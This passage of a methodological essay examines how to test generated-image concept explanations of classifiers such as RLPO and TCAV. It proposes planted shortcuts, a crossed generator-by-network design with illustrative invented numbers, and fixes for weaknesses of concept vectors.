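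AUC is also a poor way to detect a change in level. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 evaluation methods into one framework and proposes two checks on them. The Missing Labels Test concerns concepts whose labels leave out pictures they should include, and the Extra Labels Test concerns concepts whose labels include too many. AUC fails these checks when used on its own, as does mean activation difference, the other main measure that Zaigrajew and colleagues took from the same benchmark. Recall, which uses only the inputs that activate a neuron most, also fails.

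Suppose the red-fruit neuron from the earlier example is equally active on 100 pictures of red fruit and inactive on 900 other pictures.

| Description | Pictures it covers | AUC | Share of active pictures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry | 50, all active | 0.97 | 50% |
| red fruit | 100, all active | 1.00 | 100% |
| fruit | 200, half of them active | 0.75 | 100% |

AUC is nearly the same for "strawberry" and "red fruit", and recall is the same for "red fruit" and "fruit". A method could give descriptions at the wrong level for every network and still score well on one of these measures.

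### Planting a shortcut

The first three controls show whether an explanation depends on the network, but not whether it is correct. To check that, the analyst needs to know what the network's predictions depend on, as Kim and colleagues did when they printed captions on their training pictures.

For RLPO, she could add a tartan border to every tiger photograph in the training set and no others. She would first check that the network relies on the border, meaning that it classifies a bordered cow as a tiger and misses tigers without borders. She would also train a second network on the same photographs without borders for comparison. With "tartan" as a seed, the tiger score should be high for the first network and not for the second. With seeds that don't mention patterns or cloth, RLPO would have to find tartan without being given it, which is a much harder test.

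The border can also have a known abstraction level. One network's images might always have the same red tartan border, while another's might have borders in any kind of checked pattern. If RLPO returns the same red tartan for both networks, it has found the right kind of concept but missed the difference in level.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design for text. It studies methods in which one language model, the verbalizer, describes the activations of another, the target. One method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into the verbalizer while it completes a prompt. Another, LIT, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations.

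The first experiment removed the target model. On six kinds of factual question, such as the currency of a country, the language model Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the text alone. LIT, with access to the activations, also got 64%, and Patchscopes got 38%. With another model, Ministral 8B, the text alone did better than either method. Good results on these questions therefore don't show that the verbalizer got any information from the target's activations.

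Next, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained a target model on their biographies. Only the target had learned these facts, so a correct answer would have to come from the target's activations. Both methods scored zero. In later experiments, they also trained the verbalizer on invented people, with at most ten possible answers per question. They then tried a target that had not been trained on these people.

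| Model trained on the invented people | Patchscopes, average accuracy | LIT, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| target and verbalizer | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The most damaging result is in the last row, where the target had no information about the people in question, yet the verbalizer gave as many right answers, supposedly about the target's activations, as when the target did have that information. Some of these answers are probably guesses from a short list, and Patchscopes is scored as correct if any of its many attempts contains the answer. But even a correct guess attributes information to the target that it doesn't have.

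The zeros in the first row are less decisive, because the answers might be hard to read from the activations by any method. A simple linear classifier trained on the target's activations averaged only about 0.25 in the second experiment. Li and colleagues also tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger verbalizers might do better.

Stable Diffusion could cause both kinds of error. It might be unable to draw a feature that the network has learned, or it might add something that the network doesn't use, such as long hair. Researchers can test for the first error using the network with the planted shortcut, and for the second using the matching network without it.

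### RLPO's feedback experiment

In one experiment, Taparia and colleagues replaced the TCAV scores with other kinds of feedback. In one version, eight computer science students judged the pictures live. In another, GPT-4o scored each group of pictures from 0 to 1 for how well it explained the class through a named concept. Execution took 56 seconds with TCAV, 72 with GPT-4o and 180 with the students.

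The results table lists the TCAV version as giving explanations specific to the model, and the student and GPT-4o versions as not doing so. This follows from the design, because the students and GPT-4o saw only pictures and their feedback couldn't depend on GoogleNet's activations. TCAV feedback can depend on those activations, but the table doesn't show how much the final pictures depend on them.

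The experiment could have measured this, because the runs with GPT-4o and the students are effectively RLPO with GoogleNet removed. If "zoo" also turned into tigers when GPT-4o gave the scores, the tigers in the original run would be weak evidence about GoogleNet. Taparia and colleagues don't report how general the pictures were or how similar they were across the three versions. Even with those results, the comparison would isolate GoogleNet's influence less well than one with coin flips, since GPT-4o has the name of the class and may reward pictures of it.

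They also ran RLPO for goldfish and tigers on four ImageNet classifiers, which could have allowed a comparison between networks. But the five explanation plots in their appendix each show a different class, so readers can't use them to see whether two networks lead to different concepts for the same class. Even that comparison would be a weak test of the generator's role, because all four networks learned the same labels and might well rely on similar features.

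### Fine-tuning on generated tigers

The tiger experiment did change the network. GoogleNet's important concepts for tigers were two colour combinations, which both scored 0.66, and "blurry image", which matched the background. Taparia and colleagues wanted the network to rely more on the animal, so they generated 100 pictures of tigers based on the two colour concepts, fine-tuned GoogleNet on them and ran RLPO again. The scores of both colour concepts rose to 1.0, "whiskers" appeared as a new concept, and accuracy stayed about the same.

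This shows that the scores respond to a change in the network. What GoogleNet learned is less clear, because the training pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2 and the concept pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the two generators may share a recognisable style. If fine-tuning taught GoogleNet to associate that style with tigers, the scores for many generated concepts would rise, whatever their colours. Fine-tuning a second copy on real tiger photographs would help to show whether this happened, as would scoring generated pictures of something irrelevant, such as blue cups.

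Taparia and colleagues conclude that the network now uses only tiger pixels. But they don't report the new score for "blurry image", which would show whether the background still matters.

The experiment provides no clear evidence about abstraction level. "Whiskers" isn't necessarily more specific than "orange and black", since cats, seals and rats all have them. The higher scores could even make RLPO's concepts more general, because a seed that starts at 1.0 instead of 0.66 needs no updates and keeps its original, possibly broader, pictures. Finding out would require comparing how general the pictures were before and after fine-tuning.

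### The hair-colour experiment

Of RLPO's tests, the one on a blonde-hair classifier comes closest to testing a known shortcut. Taparia and colleagues chose a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because earlier studies had found gender bias in this task. RLPO scored "female face" higher than "male face" for the class "blonde", which agrees with those studies.

However, the researchers had themselves added gender to the seed prompts. The experiment shows that RLPO can confirm a bias the analyst already suspects, which TCAV can do with collected photographs, but not that RLPO would have discovered the bias from neutral seeds.

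The score could also reflect hair instead of gender. If Stable Diffusion draws women with longer or lighter hair than men, "female face" would score higher even for a classifier that ignores gender. The missing control is a second classifier trained on equal numbers of blonde and non-blonde men and women, tested with the same generated faces. If the original score reflects gender, the gap between the scores for female and male faces should shrink or disappear. If the gap stays the same, the hair in the pictures is a likely cause.

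The analysts mostly set the level of these concepts by choosing the words "female face" and "male face". The "male face" pictures became more specific as the men gained long blonde hair, but "blonde" is the class itself, and the hair's length may come from Stable Diffusion.

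## Separating the two sources in one experiment

Perhaps the long blonde hair appears only when the classifier responds to hair length and the generator also draws long hair readily. To detect this kind of dependence, a researcher has to test every combination of classifier and generator, because changing only one of them wouldn't reveal it.

### A crossed design

The researcher runs RLPO several times on each of the four combinations of generator (A or B) and network (trained or random), and measures the abstraction level of the final pictures in bits of shared information content. A higher value means a more specific concept.

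No published study seems to have separated the two sources for generated concepts, so the design is a proposal. The closest is the comparison by Astolfi and colleagues, which combined three generators with four classifiers and repeated each calculation five times on resampled pictures. But the generators received no feedback from the classifiers, which therefore couldn't influence the pictures. All four classifiers were trained on ImageNet, so none had random weights. The main results also average over the classifiers, which hides whether the difference between two generators depends on the classifier.

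In the proposed design, every run uses the same class photographs, layer and seed prompts. The researcher fixes the order of the seeds, because RLPO's Q-network would otherwise choose different seeds for different networks. She gives each seed its own copy of the generator, so that updates for "mud" can't change the pictures for "stripes". She switches off the stopping threshold, because some random networks would pass it from the start, and ends every run after 30 updates instead.

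Ten runs per combination would be a reasonable start. Each run with a random network needs newly drawn weights. The level in run *r* with generator *g* and network *n* is then

$$Y_{gnr} = \mu + G_g + N_n + I_{gn} + e_{gnr}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *G* is the effect of the generator and *N* is the effect of the network. *I* is the interaction, the part that depends on the particular combination of generator and network, and *e* is the variation between runs.

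*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem with medical images that a program alters until a classifier changes its answer. Such an image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's prior or artefacts of the optimisation. The crossed design separates the first two, but any effect the updates have in all four combinations ends up in *μ*. For example, if 30 updates always reduce variety, every concept becomes more specific and the comparison doesn't show it. The researcher can check for this by measuring the level before the first update and adding runs with shuffled preferences.

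### Three invented cases

The variation between the four averages splits exactly into three parts. Let *a* and *b* be the average levels for generator A with the trained and the random network, and *c* and *d* the same for generator B. The sums of squares are

$$SS_{\text{network}} = \frac{(a-b+c-d)^2}{4}$$

$$SS_{\text{generator}} = \frac{(a+b-c-d)^2}{4}$$

$$SS_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{(a-b-c+d)^2}{4}$$

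All the levels in this table are invented.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained network | 7 bits | 5.0 bits | 7 bits |
| A, random network | 3 bits | 4.8 bits | 3 bits |
| B, trained network | 6 bits | 2.1 bits | 3 bits |
| B, random network | 2 bits | 1.9 bits | 3 bits |
| Sum of squares, network | 16 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Sum of squares, generator | 1 | 8.41 | 4 |
| Sum of squares, interaction | 0 | 0 | 4 |
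| Total | 17 | 8.45 | 12 |

In case 1, the choice of network explains 16/17 of the variation, or 94%. The trained network gives a concept 4 bits more specific than a random network does, whichever generator draws the pictures, so the concept fits one-sixteenth as many kinds of thing. Here it would be fair to say that training the network makes the concepts specific.

In case 2, the generator explains 8.41/8.45, or more than 99%. Generator A draws much more specific pictures than B even when the network has learned nothing. A move from general to specific with generator A would therefore not be evidence about the network, although the network could still determine which specific thing the pictures show.

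In case 3, the network, the generator and their interaction each explain a third of the variance in abstraction level. The concept becomes specific only when the trained network is paired with generator A. One possible reason is that the network responds most strongly to something generator B can't produce.

Small differences need to be compared with the variation between runs. If the level has a standard deviation of 1 bit across runs and each combination has ten runs, the difference between trained and random networks has a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32 bits. The difference of 0.2 bits in case 2 could therefore easily be chance. The interaction, which is A's gap between trained and random networks minus B's gap, is harder to detect because its standard error is twice as large, at 0.63 bits.

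The percentages also depend on which generators the researcher picks. If she replaces B in case 1 with a generator that draws much broader pictures, it might give 4 bits with the trained network and 0 with the random one. The trained network still adds 4 bits with either generator, but its share falls from 94% to 64% because the generators now differ more. The 94% therefore applies to two particular generators and two kinds of network. The difference in bits is easier to carry over to another study.

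### Why the interaction belongs to neither side

In case 3, the level rises from 3 bits with generator B and a random network to 7 bits with generator A and the trained network. If the researcher changes the generator and the network one at a time, in either order, the first change leaves the level at 3 bits and the second adds all 4. This method therefore attributes the whole rise to whichever she changes second. She could attribute half to each, but the data don't support that split any better than another.

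An interaction can also come from the choice of scale. Case 1 has no interaction when the levels are measured in bits, but when they are converted to numbers of ImageNet classes (about 8, 125, 16 and 250), the interaction accounts for 9% of the variation. Training narrows the concept by a factor of 16 with each generator, which removes 117 classes with A and 234 with B. The researcher should therefore choose the scale before she sees the results. Rescaling can't remove the interaction in case 3, because B gives the same level with both networks on any scale.

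Image generators do have gaps that could produce case 3. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared real photographs with pictures generated from the same captions. They described both with an autoencoder that has 32,000 features, and scored each feature *k* by

$$\delta(k) = \sigma(\text{average strength in generated pictures} - \text{average strength in real ones})$$

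A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both. They call a feature suppressed if its score is below 0.1, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2, and exaggerated if its score is above 0.9. They applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included wooden backgrounds and palm trees.

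If a network relies on the white space around a paragraph to recognise a letter, a generator that rarely draws white space will probably never show it. Conversely, if the generator exaggerates wooden backgrounds, they could turn up in the explanations of many networks that don't use them.

Case 3 could come from a gap in generator B, or from the same 30 updates moving B less than A. To tell which, the researcher can prompt B directly for whatever A ended up drawing and score the pictures with the trained network. If B can't draw it, B has a gap. If B draws it well and the pictures score highly, B could have reached the concept, and the interaction may shrink with more updates.

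Li and colleagues found what looks like a strong interaction in language models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% with LIT when it read the activations of a copy of itself, and Ministral 8B averaged 61% when it did the same with its own copy. When they trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, the average was only about 8%. They used a single layer for this pairing, but Llama still scored about 61% when reading its own copy at that layer.

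Ministral and Llama each read their own activations well, so the 8% doesn't show that Ministral is a poor reader or that Llama's activations are hard to read. But the comparison omits the fourth combination, Llama reading Ministral's activations, so we can't calculate how much of the drop is an interaction between reader and activations.

### Equal updates or equal scores

An experimenter can make the runs comparable by stopping each one after 30 updates or when its score first reaches 0.7, but the two rules can give different answers. This invented example shows two generators with the same trained network.

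| Updates | Score, A | Level, A | Score, B | Level, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 3 bits | 0.70 | 5 bits |
| 20 | 0.62 | 4 bits | 0.78 | 6 bits |
| 30 | 0.70 | 5 bits | 0.84 | 7 bits |

After 30 updates, B's concept is 2 bits more specific than A's. At a score of 0.70, both concepts are at 5 bits. Specificity changes with score in the same way for both generators, but B progresses in fewer updates.

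Comparing the generators after equal numbers of updates shows what the same amount of training does to each one. If they are compared at equal scores instead, the result shows how specific the pictures have become by the time the network responds to them equally often. A user who runs RLPO with its normal threshold will see something closer to this equal-score result.

Equal scores are much less suitable for comparing trained and random networks, because some random networks may never reach 0.7. If the researcher leaves those runs out, she keeps only the random networks that happen to give high scores to what the generator draws anyway. A random network's score of 0.7 also doesn't reflect anything it has learned, so it isn't usefully comparable to a trained network's 0.7.

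The experimenter doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to compare pictures at equal updates or at equal scores. If she saves the pictures and scores after every update, she can compare trained and random networks at equal updates, and compare generators both at equal updates and at equal scores.

### Shared training data

The crossed design treats the generator and the network as separate, but they may have learned the same associations from similar pictures. Taparia and colleagues used classifiers trained on ImageNet and a generator trained on web photographs, and they didn't measure how much the two sets of images overlap.

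Suppose the generator and the network both learned from photographs in which tigers stand in tall grass. The network responds only to the tiger, but the generator adds grass to every tiger it generates. The pictures turn into tigers in grass with the trained network but not with random networks. The analysis then attributes a concept as specific as "tiger in grass" to the network, although the generator added the grass.

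Swapping the generator would reveal this only if the new one draws tigers without grass, which is far from certain because open image generators often share training data. Bohacek and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images, played a key role in training them. If both generators add the grass, the measured share for the generator will be too small, and the 94% in case 1 would overstate how much depends on the network.

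One solution is to train everything from scratch on pictures whose associations are known. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a dataset, called Elements, which contains simple shapes with different colours, textures and positions. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In another, red and triangle always occur together. Creating a picture takes 0.004 seconds, so large training sets are quick to generate.

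A researcher could train one small generator and one classifier on each version of the training data, then pair each generator with each classifier. For each pair, she would start from the seed "triangle", explain the class "striped triangle" and count the red triangles. The count also measures abstraction level, since "red triangle" is more specific than "triangle".

The generator that learned only red triangles should draw them red with either classifier. The other generator can draw triangles in any colour, so more red ones should appear when the classifier has learned to link red with triangles. If they don't, the feedback isn't transmitting what the classifier learned. Success would show that the method can work, but Stable Diffusion has far more associations, and nobody has a list of them.

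### Whether the network uses the general concept

Even a clear result from the crossed design does not show how general a feature the network responds to. If a run ends with ten kinds of striped object and a TCAV score of 1.0 for zebras, the pictures are general, but the network may respond to something narrower.

All ten objects might share a texture, such as thin black and white bands. Shirts, road crossings and barcodes can have this texture, so the concept still fits many kinds of object, but it is narrower than "stripes". A network that responds to it might not respond to orange or wide stripes.

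A single picture can also carry the whole score. Suppose that one of the ten pictures shows zebra hide and that the zebra output depends only on the direction *z* in the activations, which stands for zebra hide. If the concept vector is the average of the pictures, it includes 0.1*z*. With a gradient of *z*, scaled to length 1, and everything else at right angles to it, the derivative is

$$z \cdot (s + 0.1z + \dots) = 0.1$$

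where *s* stands for stripes in general. This is small but positive for every zebra photograph, so the TCAV score is 1.0. The score would be the same if the network responded strongly to all ten pictures.

To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher can put stripes on several kinds of thing and test each separately. She makes pairs of pictures that differ only in their stripes, such as striped and plain cloth, striped and plain walls, and tigers and zebras with and without stripes. For each kind of thing, she averages the change in the zebra output:

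$$D = \text{average of } \big[h_{\text{zebra}}(\text{striped}) - h_{\text{zebra}}(\text{plain})\big]$$

Here *h* is the output before the network converts it to a probability. The invented results below assume that the cloth and walls have black and white stripes.

| What the network responds to | Cloth | Walls | Tigers | Zebras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes of any kind | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
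| black and white stripes | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| zebra hide | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

Only the first row supports the general concept "stripes". If the second pattern appears, the researcher should repeat the cloth test with orange and black stripes, because something else about tigers may have blocked the response. She also has to check the edited pictures, since a program that removes a tiger's stripes may change its fur or colour as well.

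These changes in output show how stripes affect the network's response to pictures of cloth and walls, but the explanation is about zebras, so the researcher also computes a separate concept vector for each kind of striped thing and tests it on real zebra photographs. If the vectors from cloth, walls and tigers all raise the zebra output about as much as the vector from zebras, the network probably uses stripes at the general level. She should compare the sizes of the derivatives as well as the TCAV scores.

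### Weaknesses of concept vectors

This second part of the test depends on concept vectors, which have several weaknesses, including entanglement, where a vector for one concept also represents another. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangle", the TCAV scores were high for stripes and triangles, as expected, but also for red. When they trained a network on a version without this association, only stripes and triangles scored highly across several layers.

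Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably doesn't use red, because it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly. This isn't conclusive. In that version red guarantees a triangle, so a network could use it as extra evidence without making a mistake. Either way, the score alone can't distinguish a colour the network uses from one that merely accompanies the shape.

Entanglement can also make a concept vector encode the absence of other concepts. The vector for red partly meant "not blue" and "not green", because a shape in Elements has only one colour. A vector for stripes could likewise mean "not spots", so a high score might reflect the absence of spots.

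Comparing striped cloth with plain cloth instead of random photographs largely cancels out the effect of the cloth. In a test on skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of comparison pictures can substantially change what a vector means. Classifiers for the medical features were 50–65% accurate when the comparison pictures were random and 60–75% accurate when they were labelled as lacking the feature, which is still poor.

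Different layers can also give contradictory results. For a class of solid red squares, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. To see how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score:

$$\text{consistency} = |2q - 1|$$

where *q* is the share of layers at which the concept scores higher than random vectors do. If three of four layers agree, the consistency is 0.5. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average was 0.87, so most layers agreed, but 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower.

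In that network, a linear classifier could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested. Yet stripes influenced the tiger class at the penultimate layer and seemed to have no effect at earlier ones. A researcher who tested a single layer could have concluded either that stripes influence the tiger class or that they don't, depending on the layer. At the penultimate layer, stripes also positively influenced the leopard class. Leopards have spots, so the vector labeled "stripes" may represent patterned surfaces in general.

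Vectors can also depend on position. When Nicolson and colleagues computed a vector from pictures with stripes on the left, it represented stripes on the left. For the class "striped triangles on the left", such vectors scored highly, while vectors for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random ones. This could distort the comparison between cloth and walls if the generator fills the frame with cloth but puts walls in the background. Shifting or mirroring the pictures before computing the vectors would reduce the problem.

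The most serious weakness is that a linear classifier is fitted to find the direction that best separates two sets of pictures, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022, *Navigating Neural Space*). Suppose that adding stripes raises each of two activations by 1, so the true direction is (1, 1). If the class output has the gradient (1, −1), the two changes cancel and stripes have no effect on the output.

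Now suppose that unrelated features give the first activation a variance of 4, compared with 1 for the second. A common type of linear classifier divides each difference by the activation's variance, because noisy activations are less useful for separating the sets. Its vector points along (0.25, 1), and the derivative has the same sign as 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The TCAV score is 0, which suggests that stripes strongly count against the class. If the variances were swapped, the score would be 1, even though the network ignores stripes in both cases.

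Pahde and colleagues recommend using the difference between the two average activations instead, which here gives the vector (1, 1) and a derivative of zero. In tests with artificially inserted features, this vector was closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets.

They also tested TCAV on computer-drawn birds whose class depends on a single part, such as the beak. The network has to use that part, so the score should be far from 0.5. With the difference of averages, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks tested. With linear classifiers, they were closer to 0.5 for two of the three. But this measure ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 for a part the network needs would also count as perfect.

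RLPO uses logistic regression, one of the classifiers that fell short. Its scores vary little between runs, but a stable vector can still point in the wrong direction. Replacing logistic regression with the difference of averages would be simple and could change which pictures the generator learns to produce.

If all the striped pictures show cloth and the comparison pictures don't, the difference of averages still includes cloth, so the plain cloth pictures remain necessary. Linear classifiers are better at detecting whether a concept is present, so a researcher should use one to test whether a vector learned from cloth can recognise striped walls, then switch to the difference of averages to test whether those stripes affect the zebra output.
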